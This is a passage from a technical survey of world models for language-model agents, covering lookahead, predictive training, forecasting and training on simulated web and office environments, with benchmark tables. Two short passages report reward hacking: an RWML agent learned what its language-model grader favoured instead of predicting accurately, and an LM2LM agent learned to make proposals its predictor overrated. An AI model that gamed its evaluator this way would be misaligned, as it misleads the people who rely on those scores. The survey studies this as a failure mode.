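Lookahead can also be limited to the few actions that the agent can't undo. In WebShop, buying a product ends the episode, so a wrong purchase is final. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues used their world model only for this step. When the agent wanted to buy, the world model predicted the outcome. If it predicted success, the purchase went ahead, and otherwise the agent continued shopping. The researchers varied the maximum number of checks per task:

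| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

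Every agent did better with checks than without, although gains of one or two points could be due to chance. Agents of medium strength gained the most, especially GPT-4-turbo. A weak agent may be unable to find a better product after a rejection, and a strong agent makes fewer mistakes for the check to catch. Strength only partly explains the gains, though, because GPT-4.1 started only slightly above GPT-4-turbo but gained far less.

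More checks did not always help. GPT-4o kept improving up to 50 checks, but GPT-4-turbo and Gemini did best with two. Li and colleagues explain that each check adds to the agent's history and changes its later behavior, which can lead the agent into situations that the world model predicts less well. Repeated checks also give the world model more chances to approve a wrong purchase.

Simulating only the purchase avoids many of the difficulties of simulating every click. The world model has to predict just one step, and most of what it needs is already in the history: the instruction, the chosen product and the selected size and colour. It doesn't have to invent search results, which was its main weakness in longer WebShop rollouts. It also adds little computation, because the agent doesn't simulate every page leading up to the purchase.

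The two errors also have different consequences. If the world model wrongly rejects a good purchase, the agent usually loses a few clicks, though it may end up with a worse product. If the model wrongly approves a bad purchase, the agent is no worse off than if it had bought without checking. Lookahead at every step doesn't limit the harm in this way, because a bad prediction can lead the agent to replace a good action with a bad one.

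### A policy that does not improve

Unlike Dreamer's training, lookahead doesn't change the policy. Without some form of memory, the agent will propose the same poor actions the next time it sees the same page. With three candidates and a depth of one, a ten-step task takes at least 80 model calls instead of 10, and this number doesn't fall with practice.

Lookahead also can't find a good action unless the policy proposes one among its three candidates, even if the predictions and scores are perfect. Dreamer, by contrast, can gradually make a rare action more likely if it leads to high returns in imagined rollouts.

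These agents also lack a critic like the one that lets Dreamer use short rollouts for long tasks. WebDreamer's scorer must estimate whether the agent is on track from a description of the next page, without learning from the outcomes of earlier tasks. This makes it especially hard for the scorer to be as accurate as lookahead requires when success is many pages away.

LWM-Planner and WorldEvolver partly make up for this by storing experience as text, but the agent must reread that text at each decision. Only the trained version of Imagine-then-Plan improves the policy itself, and its reinforcement learning takes place in the real environment. Imagined steps inform the agent's choices but don't replace real practice as they do in Dreamer.

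## Teaching an agent to use its predictions

WebDreamer simulates on a fixed schedule, but an agent could instead decide when to consult a world model and what to try in it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this without special training.

### Agents with an exact simulator

Nine vision-language models played FrozenLake and Sokoban, found their way through realistic rooms, and controlled a robot arm. At each step, the agent could either act or first try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The copy always predicted correctly, so errors in the world model can't explain the results:

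| Model | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator | Share of tasks in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
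| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and none gained more than two points. The test had 684 tasks, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but Llama-4-Maverick's drop of eight points is less likely to be. GPT-5's result on FrozenLake, where a wrong move can end the game, is the most promising. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, or eight more games out of 64, although it consulted the simulator in only 13 of the 64 games.

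The models used simulation even less when they answered questions about pictures. The simulator here was Wan2.1, a video generator that showed what a described change would look like. GPT-5 never used it, and access to it changed no model's average accuracy by more than a point. Switching to a newer generator or adding a prompt that encouraged simulation made almost no difference.

Qian and colleagues also ran the four agent tasks with instructions to simulate every action first. Average success fell on all four, by more than when simulation was optional. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, but this is only a correlation, since an agent that is already stuck has more reason to use the simulator. The procedure may also have put frequent users at a disadvantage because, as Qian and colleagues describe it, simulated and real steps count towards the same limit.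 An agent that simulates every move once can therefore make only half as many real moves, though how much this matters depends on how generous the limit was.

They trace the failures to three decisions that the agents made badly:

- **What to simulate.** Agents often tested only the answer they already favoured, which could confirm a guess but couldn't reveal a better option. On the picture questions, vague requests produced ambiguous images.
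- **How to read the result.** Agents misread predictions, or dismissed them and became more confident in a wrong first belief.
- **When to act on it.** Some agents planned again after every simulation and repeated the same actions without making progress.

One remedy they suggest is to propose several possibilities and simulate each of them, which WebDreamer's fixed procedure already does.

GPT-4o assigned the causes of failure, so it is uncertain how common each one is. Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so current agents may use a simulator better than those in the test.

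Agents seem able to learn some better habits for using predictions. After training on 531 successful episodes of working with a simulator, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator more often, and its success rate on FrozenLake rose from 45% to 48%, a gain of only two games. Its accuracy on picture questions outside its training data fell by a point. Other researchers have trained agents on many more predictions.

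### Learning what actions do

An agent that learns by behaviour cloning sees only what happens after an expert's actions. It never finds out what a wrong click does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add this information as follows:

1. In each state of an expert's recording, the untrained agent suggests several other actions.
2. The agent carries out each of them in the real environment and records the next state.
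3. The agent's language model learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, for the expert's actions as well as the alternatives.
4. The same model then learns to copy the expert.

This requires no rewards, but the environment must be able to return to the same state for each alternative. After training, the agent acts without writing predictions.

Learning to predict first improved on behaviour cloning alone in all 24 combinations of three small models and eight environments. Both methods used the same expert recordings and the same number of training steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 47.3% to 58.6% in WebShop, from 80.5% to 85.9% in ALFWorld, and from 4.9% to 8.5% on a smaller version of WebArena. The gain was larger in unfamiliar ALFWorld households (63.3% to 78.1%). In the three environments where the researchers then added reinforcement learning, the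 agents that had learned to predict still performed better.

A second version, self-reflection, has the model compare the real outcomes and explain why the expert's action was better. For example, it might write that a red shirt matches the requested style but costs more than the budget allows. The agent then learns to write such an explanation followed by the expert's action. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success from 17.2% to 32.2%, while next-state prediction reached 25.0%.

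The real outcomes matter. WebShop success was 58.2% with them, but fell to 25.0%, well below behaviour cloning alone, when the model explained the expert's actions without being given any alternatives or their results.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a much smaller benefit from next-state prediction when reproducing an earlier experiment. With Qwen2.5-7B in familiar ALFWorld households, next-state prediction raised the score from 78.1% to 82.8% in the original experiment, but only from 84.9% to 85.6% in the reproduction. Behaviour cloning worked better in the reproduction, which left less to gain, so some of the original benefit may disappear when the cloning is well tuned.

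The same paper proposes a different training signal, RWML. The agent collects its own episodes, then for each step reasons about the action and predicts the next state. A separate model turns the predicted and real states into vectors that represent their meaning. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise. A correct paraphrase is therefore rewarded, whereas ordinary next-state prediction trains the model to reproduce the exact words. RWML also leaves out most of the steps that are easy to predict.

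The paper tests RWML alone and as preparation for reinforcement learning on task success. The second benchmark, τ²-Bench, has the agent resolve customers' problems by talking to a simulated user and calling software tools:

| Training | ALFWorld (Qwen2.5-7B) | τ²-Bench (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Exact-word prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
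| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Exact-word prediction, then reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then reinforcement learning | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The second row is a control that uses the same data and amount of training as RWML but rewards the agent only for writing its answer in the right format. This hardly helped, so most of RWML's gain must come from learning to predict correctly.

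Training the agents to predict exact words made them worse until they were also trained to choose actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, that second stage was behaviour cloning, which may be why the two papers' findings on this method seem to conflict. The agent in the last row had more training than the one that used only reinforcement learning. But the agent in the row above also had an extra stage, which didn't improve its results on ALFWorld.

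RWML may work partly by teaching agents which actions are useless. The share of invalid or uninformative actions in ALFWorld fell from 59% to 39%, and the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench fell from 25% to 9%. But RWML did little for Qwen2.5-7B on τ²-Bench, so a weak model may learn to predict without choosing better actions. The reward also has to be hard to exploit. When a language model graded the predictions and gave partial credit, ALFWorld success dropped to 3.6%, and the agent sometimes earned reward by learning what the grader favored instead of predicting accurately.

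### Predicting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning already produces the data that a separate prediction stage would need, because every action in an episode is followed by its result. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, therefore train one model on both tasks at once. Their method, PaW, minimises

L = L_RL + λ · L_WM

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and L_WM is the loss for predicting the next observation. The weight λ is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's average return on the task to the maximum return, so it falls from 1 when the agent fails every attempt to 0 when it always succeeds. The prediction loss therefore has the most weight when the agent rarely succeeds and rewards provide little information.

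Observations contain many details that nobody could predict, such as product codes. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, is −ln p for a word to which the model gave probability p, and training on it raises the model's score for that word in proportion to 1 − p. For a product code with a probability of 0.001, this factor is almost 1. PaW uses a loss of 1 − p, which changes the factor to p(1 − p), or about 0.001, so the code has little effect on training. PaW also ignores words that already have a probability above 0.2, and trains only on the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain what to do.

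Lu and colleagues added PaW to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then changed parts of it, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and averaging over three training runs:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with cross-entropy | 68.5% | 57.2% |
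| PaW with actions and observations mismatched | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random words as observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |

In the fourth row, the model trains on real observations paired with the wrong actions. Most of the gain disappears, so the benefit depends on learning which result follows which action, not just on reading more shop pages during training. The choice of loss also matters, since cross-entropy did worse than no prediction.

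PaW added about 2% to the training time. Its gains on WebShop were smaller for larger models: 4.0 points with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 with 14 billion. Llama-3.2-3B improved the most, from a success rate of 4.0% with GRPO alone to 62.2% with PaW. With GRPO alone, it completed too few purchases to learn much from them. Predicting pages gave it a training signal before it began to succeed, much as reconstructing images gives Dreamer something to learn before it finds rewards.

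Agents trained with PaW, RWML or the next-state version of early experience don't generate imagined observations when they act, so their gains can't come from comparing simulated outcomes the way WebDreamer's do. They are closer to MR.Q's gains from predictive training. The agents may still anticipate some consequences in their ordinary reasoning, but a higher success rate doesn't show whether they do.

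### Writing a prediction before acting

An agent can also learn to include a prediction in the reasoning it writes before each action. Even without training, this may help a little. When Qian and colleagues removed the simulator and required GPT-5 to predict the result of each FrozenLake move, its success rate rose from 77% to 82%. With optional access to the exact simulator, it reached 89%.

*Dyna-Think* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to make such predictions for ordinary computer tasks. It starts with reasoning written by the 685-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o shortens this to the reasoning that leads to the action, the action itself and a simulation of the action's effects. Qwen2.5-32B then learns to imitate the shortened version.

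In a second stage, the agent works on real tasks and learns from the results. Yu and colleagues tried three prediction targets: the whole next state, only the change in state, and a critique of the agent's simulation. GPT-4o writes the critique by comparing the simulation with what happened and identifying what the simulation missed. If the agent planned to copy a file into a folder, the critique might be that it should first check that the folder exists. The agent learns to write such critiques in its own reasoning, then trains on its successful episodes. The method is named after Sutton's Dyna, but this policy training uses real episodes, not imagined ones.

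Yu and colleagues report that the full method outperformed training on successful episodes alone, and that learning from critiques was effective. They also found that agents with better world models performed better. When a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, the 32-billion-parameter agent solved about as many tasks as R1 while writing half as much text. The main tests covered five of the ten areas in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, because current models could solve very few tasks in some of the others.

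The shorter reasoning shows that R1's full text contained a lot that the agent didn't need, but not that the agent needs the simulation that remains. Testing that would require removing the simulation and keeping the rest. *Dyna-Mind* (2025) also aims to teach agents to simulate from experience. Li and colleagues' survey places it among models of physical environments, such as households, and Dyna-Think among models of digital ones.

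### Separating the forecast from the training

*Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest attempt to separate the two effects. Its 2-billion-parameter agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Before each action, the agent writes a forecast of the steps it expects to take and the probability that they will lead to the right answer. This written probability plays the same role as the value estimate from Dreamer's critic.

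Zhang, Zhou and colleagues first tried to teach an agent to use its predictions in the usual way, by fine-tuning on examples and then applying reinforcement learning. The agent used the required format 99.97% of the time but answered few additional questions correctly. The results were similar with Llama-3.2-3B and slightly negative with Qwen2.5-7B. They call this the format-capability gap, meaning that the agent learns the format of a forecast without learning to make a good one.

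They therefore added forecasts much earlier, during a training stage on 200 billion tokens of agent recordings. Another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote these forecasts after seeing how each recording continued. The researchers then fine-tuned agents with and without the forecast format and gave them all the same reinforcement learning. These are the average scores on seven sets of questions:

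| Earlier training | Agent acts without a written forecast | Agent writes a forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| Recordings with added forecasts | 45.2% | 49.1% |

Training on forecasts didn't help an agent that wrote no forecasts before acting. Writing forecasts added 0.9 points after ordinary training and 3.9 points after training on forecasts. In this experiment, the gain therefore depended on what the agent wrote before acting, which the results for PaW and RWML can't show.

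A final stage rewards good forecasts as well as correct answers and raised the average to 50.6%. If the agent states a probability q, it receives

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A forecast of 90% earns 0.99 after a success and −0.81 after a failure, while a forecast of 50% earns 0.75 or −0.25. This discourages false confidence. The agent also receives a reward when keywords from its forecast appear later in the episode, but this may be too easy to satisfy. In one training example, the keywords include "agent", "fact" and "search". Without the keyword reward, the average was still 50.1%.

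On competition mathematics, the complete method raised average accuracy only from 28.0% to 29.5%, but the share of problems the agent solved at least once in 30 attempts rose from 52.2% to 60.0%.

Even the results on search tasks don't establish that the agent simulates its environment, because its forecasts read more like plans. One example says to confirm a musician's name, search for an album and then find the record label. It doesn't predict what the search will return, and the instructions to DeepSeek explicitly prohibited naming anything the agent would find later. A plan like this can organise a search without any knowledge of how the environment responds.

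Writing a forecast also gives the agent more text to reason with. After fine-tuning, responses to search questions were 18.5% longer with forecasts than without. In the same experiments, next-state prediction in the style of early experience, without the special earlier training, reached 48.4% after reinforcement learning. That gain is about half of the improvement from 46.1% to 50.6%.

A more direct test would keep the trained agent fixed and alter its forecasts before it acts, as *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* does with predictions. If success fell, researchers could then alter only the predicted results and leave the plan intact, to see whether the agent relies on what it expects to happen.

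## Training a web agent on imagined episodes

Agents trained with PaW or RWML learn to predict pages but practise on real ones. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the agent practise on imagined pages, as Dreamer does with games and robots. Mistakes there do no harm, whereas an agent learning by trial and error on the live web might accidentally buy something, change an account or submit a form.

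### The DynaWeb procedure

DynaWeb starts with NNetNav, an agent with 8 billion parameters that has already learned to imitate recorded web episodes, and with the recordings themselves. Training has these steps:

1. Have GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, describe what each recorded action changed on the page. Then fine-tune the same model to predict these descriptions from the page and the action. The result is the world model.
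2. Pick a page at random from the recordings, often from the middle of an episode, along with its task.
3. Let the agent act. After each action, the world model predicts the change and writes out the next page. The rollout ends after five steps, or sooner if the world model predicts an end state.
4. Have a model judge whether the agent completed the task, for a reward of 1 or 0.
5. Replace half of the imagined episodes, chosen at random, with expert episodes from the recordings.
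6. Make episodes that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely, then return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 produce branched rollouts like Dreamer's. The method has no critic, so the final verdict assigns the same credit to everything the agent wrote during an episode.

The expert episodes matter because the agent learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. If it makes eight imagined attempts at a task and all fail, each attempt's reward equals the group's average and the agent learns nothing. If successful expert episodes replace four of those attempts, the average rises to 0.5. The update then makes the expert's actions more likely and the failed ones less likely, which resembles behaviour cloning.

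DynaWeb lacks some of Dreamer's safeguards. Its world model stays fixed while the agent changes, and it turns off the kind of penalty that kept Dreamer 4 close to recorded behaviour. It therefore relies mainly on the expert episodes to keep the agent near situations the world model was trained on.

DynaWeb's world model also takes the task as input when it predicts a page, a design that Dreamer 4 avoided. If the agent's task is to find a blue shirt, a web model with this input could learn to put one on the predicted page.

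### Results

Ding and colleagues tested DynaWeb on WebArena's sandbox copies of websites and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites:

| Agent | Method | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav | Imitation (DynaWeb's starting point) | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Go-Browse | Imitation of successful exploration | 22.3% | 30.4% |
| Lookahead agent | Simulates candidate actions before acting | 22.4% | 25.6% |
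| WebRL | Reinforcement learning on episodes from real websites | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| DynaWeb | Reinforcement learning on imagined and expert episodes | 31.0% | 38.7% |

DynaWeb almost doubled its starting agent's success on WebArena and did better than WebRL, which had explored real websites. The comparison with lookahead is less clear because Ding and colleagues describe the lookahead agent only as based on Llama-3.1-8B, so it may not have started from the same point as DynaWeb.

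The WebArena scores are averages over five sites, and the gains vary widely between them. Success on the copy of Reddit rose from 16.4% to 43.8%, but success on the map site rose only from 11.4% to 17.8%, still below GPT-4o's 20.0%. On the live GitHub site, success fell from 14.1% to 11.2%. Ding and colleagues attribute the weaker results on sites like GitHub to longer tasks, many possible actions and pages that change quickly.

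The paper gives a second WebVoyager figure for DynaWeb, 35.4%, in a later comparison of world models and doesn't explain the difference. The lower of the two figures is still above WebRL's.

### Rollout length, expert episodes and the simulator

The agent learned best from imagined rollouts of four to five steps. Shorter ones often ended before the agent could complete anything, and longer ones accumulated errors. (The text gives a limit of five steps for the main experiments, but the list of settings gives ten.) Five steps is a third of the usual length of Dreamer's rollouts, but one web action, such as submitting a search, accomplishes far more than one motor command.

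When Ding and colleagues trained on imagined episodes alone, the agent did worse than one that had only learned by imitation. With about 40% expert episodes, it did much better than the imitation-only agent, and adding more brought diminishing returns. The expert episodes came from the recordings that NNetNav had already learned to imitate, so they contained little new information about websites. They probably helped by counteracting the world model's errors and supplying successes on tasks where the agent had none. Training on expert episodes alone with the same algorithm would show how much the imagined ones contribute.

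The quality of the simulator also matters. When GPT-oss-120b was the world model but was not fine-tuned on page changes, success fell from 31.0% to 20.9% on WebArena and from 35.4% to 28.6% on WebVoyager. The agent still improved on its starting point on WebArena, but on WebVoyager's live sites it did no better than NNetNav, so the whole gain there depended on training the world model. Chae and colleagues similarly found that an untrained simulator did not help with lookahead.

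### How often an imagined episode contains an error

Ding and colleagues measured the world model's accuracy separately for small changes to a page and for actions that load a new one. For small changes, such as filling in a text box, its descriptions matched the real change 97% of the time. About 36% of actions loaded a new page. GPT-5 judged 12% of the predictions for these actions completely wrong, though the average score was 3.4 out of 4.

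These figures give a rough error rate per step. If every mismatch on a small change counts as an error, the rate is

0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.03 ≈ 0.062

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in k steps is 1 − (1 − 0.062)ᵏ. The last column shows the chance if the model predicted every new page correctly and made errors only on small changes:

| Steps | Chance of an error | Chance with perfect new pages |
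|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 28% | 9% |
| 10 | 48% | 18% |
| 20 | 72% | 32% |

Most five-step episodes are free of these errors, while most 20-step episodes contain at least one. This fits the finding that short rollouts worked best.

The true rates could be higher because the calculation ignores new pages that are only partly wrong, and the accuracy figures describe single predictions from recorded pages, not rollouts. The model also receives only the current page, the task and the two latest actions, so it can lose earlier choices that the page doesn't show. As with the WebShop model, though, errors may cluster in some episodes, and many may be harmless.

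New pages account for 36% of the steps but nearly 70% of the errors. A developer could greatly reduce errors by fetching the real page whenever a click only opens a link, and imagining only the results of actions that change something. The WebShop rollouts that began with real search results benefited from the same approach.

### Four other simulated training environments

Other systems differ in what they simulate and how much real data they use. In *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent and its world model learn from the same real episodes. DreamGym (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, 2025) simulates simplified pages. Simia (Li, Inan and colleagues, *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, 2025) uses an ordinary language model, with no extra training, to simulate the environment. The Qwen team also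 used the world model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* to train agents.

| System | World model | Real data behind it | Result in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebEvolver | Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | The agent's own episodes on 1,516 tasks | About 10% better than self-training without a world model |
| DreamGym | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Public recordings, with up to 20,000 steps in one test | Slightly worse than real training in WebShop and clearly worse in ALFWorld |
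| Simia | o4-mini, prompted | 76 to 5,000 example episodes | Better than real training on office tasks |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Up to 397 billion parameters, trained in three stages | More than 10 million episodes | Better than real training on web search |

WebEvolver uses imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. Its agent attempts tasks on live sites and trains on the episodes that a language model judges successful. The world model learns from the same episodes, and the agent then practices inside it to generate more successful episodes for training. Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages do little harm because the agent is learning to choose actions, not to predict pages. DynaWeb's results with an untrained simulator suggest that this argument has limits. WebEvolver also uses its world model for lookahead, so the gain in the table may not come from training alone.

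### DreamGym and the value of a little real practice

DreamGym's world model predicts both the next state and the reward. Before each prediction, it retrieves similar past steps and reasons about what the action would do. The states are short lists of page elements instead of full page code, which makes them easier to learn. With a world model trained on just 10,000 recorded steps, the agent succeeded on more than half of WebShop's tasks.

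Chen and colleagues trained three small language models with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives averages over the six combinations, except for behaviour cloning, which has one result per model. The second column gives the number of real steps used to train the agent. The WebArena results cover only a subset of the benchmark's tasks.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
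|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

The zero in the table does not count the recordings used to train DreamGym's world model. In WebShop, training the agent only on imagined episodes worked almost as well as training it on 80,000 real steps. Imagined training did worse in ALFWorld, where it also scored slightly below behaviour cloning.

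On WebArena, training in DreamGym worked almost twice as well as training on the real sites. Training on the real sites barely worked because they are slow to run and hard to reset. Success rates were still low with DreamGym. Chen and colleagues write that they exceeded 30% with every model, but their table shows 9.1% to 14.5%, so the 30% may refer to a relative improvement.

The last row shows the most useful result. After practising in imagination, agents needed only 5,000 real steps to outperform agents that had taken 80,000 in nine of the 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, and the other three were close. Imagined practice seems to work well as preparation for a short period of real practice.

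A simulator can also generate tasks of suitable difficulty. DreamGym selects tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, since these teach it most, and generates harder variations of them. Without these variations, the success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3% in one test. Removing the world model's reasoning lowered it further, to 55.8%.

### Success in the simulator and in a browser

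An agent's score in a simulator can be a poor measure of how much it has learned. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent inside WebWorld-14B and tested it on 150 form-filling tasks. A language model judged whether the agent succeeded in the simulator, and a program checked every value it submitted in a real browser showing the same starting pages.

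| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judged success in the simulator | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Strict success in the browser | 25.6% | 44.4% |

The simulated score was far too high, partly because the simulator's judge was more lenient than the program. But the simulator showed an improvement of only about four points, compared with 19 in the browser, so a developer who looked only at the simulator might have concluded that the training had hardly worked. The tasks are also simple, because each page contains all the information needed to fill in the form.

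Imagined practice can help agents in environments that the simulator wasn't trained on. Deshpande fine-tuned world models on 239,403 recorded episodes from nine environments, then used them to train small agents for three others. Success rates rose by up to 47 percentage points over the untrained agents, but this comparison doesn't show how the method compares with real practice.

### Where simulated practice beat real practice

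Simia's simulator receives a description of the available tools, the format of their responses, the history so far and one example episode. It then makes up the tools' responses and decides at the end whether the agent succeeded. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate simulated episodes, then continued with reinforcement learning in either the simulator or the real environment. They tested the agents on OfficeBench, a set of tasks involving documents, calendars and email:

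| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback. When an action fails in the real environment, the agent sees a short, fixed error message. In one example, the simulator instead returned an explanation that a planned meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan.

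o4-mini is much better than the agent at these tasks, scoring 86.3% on those with two applications, so its explanations may help partly because they pass on a stronger model's knowledge. A developer could also add more helpful error messages to the real environment. On τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, simulated reinforcement learning added only two to three points. Li and colleagues did not compare it with real training there because the benchmark itself needs a simulated customer.

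*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a second case, in web search. Its world model is weak at predicting real search results, so the Qwen team had it simulate fictional worlds. Each of the 1,000 worlds has a database of 300 to 500 rows, with entries such as the best-selling phones of 2029. The database supplies the correct answers, and the world model writes search results that match it. Because the facts are invented, the agent can't answer from memory and is less likely to mistake them for real ones.

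On WideSearch, where agents collect information from the real web into tables, this training raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3 out of 100. Training with a live search engine raised it to 45.6 over the first 60 steps. The world model was instructed to leave full answers out of the search snippets, so the agent had to open pages to find them. It went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent trained on live search went from 2.5 to 1.5. This advantage also came from making the environment more instructive, and a developer could shorten a real search engine's snippets in the same way.

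Without such instructions, simulated practice slightly lowered the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test of tasks across 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. The score rose to 36.1% when the team told the world model what the hidden databases and permissions contained and had it introduce errors and incomplete results. For a third type of task, the team generated 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant. Practice in them raised the agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second didn't improve.

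Agents can also train on the live web instead of imagined episodes. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that learned by reinforcement learning on real websites and set a record for open-source agents on live-web benchmarks.

### Predicting the results of research experiments

Imagined practice is most attractive when each real attempt is expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI research in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how a small language model is trained. Testing one proposal means training that model from scratch, which can take about 45 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning might need 25,600 such tests, which would cost more than $16 million.

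Their method, LM2LM, replaces most of these tests with predictions by GPT-6-sol, which reads the results of 100 real experiments and estimates how much each new proposal would help. The agent learns from these estimates, and its proposals and their predicted results join the imagined research histories it practises on. At three points during training, Lin and colleagues run the proposals with the highest predicted gains and give the real results to GPT-6-sol, bringing the total to 200 real experiments.

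They then tested proposed new training setups by running them. The table covers ordinary language models, which write one word after another. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Source of proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 real results in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
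| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 real results in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM training | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained agent outperformed the larger model that had supplied its rewards. Producing its training data cost about $40,000, and reinforcement learning brought the total to $56,000, compared with $60,000 for 300 real experiments.

The method depends on the new real results. Without them, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, by the end of a longer training run. The agent had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated, another case of model exploitation. With new results, the predictor was still right 61% of the time. DynaWeb does not use new real results to correct its world model.

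One overrated proposal was to change the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) for a small model called NanoChat. The predictor predicted a clear improvement, but the change made the model worse. Without new results, such proposals grew from 30% to 79% of those for NanoChat. After the first round of real tests, their share fell to 8%.

With the same total of 200 real experiments, testing the agent's highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1, compared with 10.8 for testing randomly chosen ones. The agent is about to learn to repeat the highest-rated proposals, so testing them catches the most damaging errors.

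## What open environments take away

Lin and colleagues could correct their predictor because they could run any proposed experiment and measure the result. Dreamer has the same advantage in games and simulated robots, where the real environment supplies both new data and rewards. But with websites, office systems and human users, much of the state is invisible, rewards are rare, and an agent can't always try an action just to see what happens.

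### State that no page shows

In Zhu's notation, an agent in state s receives observation o with probability p(o | s), so two different states can produce the same page. Suppose a product page looks the same whether the server has one medium shirt left or none. Clicking "buy" leads to a confirmation in the first case and an error message in the second. If the shirt is sold out 20% of the time, a world model given only the page can do no better than assign an 80% probability to a confirmation. More training data would make this estimate more precise, but it wouldn't reveal whether a shirt is left.

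Dreamer also deals with hidden state, such as the monster that may be waiting round a corner. Its model samples from possible outcomes, and the policy practises on all of them. The same approach could work for the shirt, which is either in stock or not. It works less well for an email from a colleague, because the possible contents are almost unlimited. As with search results, the model can write a plausible email, but the agent needs the meeting time from the real one.

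Office systems hide rules as well as facts. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested agents on ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage equipment, IT problems and user accounts. Their system contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are programs that run automatically when certain records change. Two of the workflows can interact like this:

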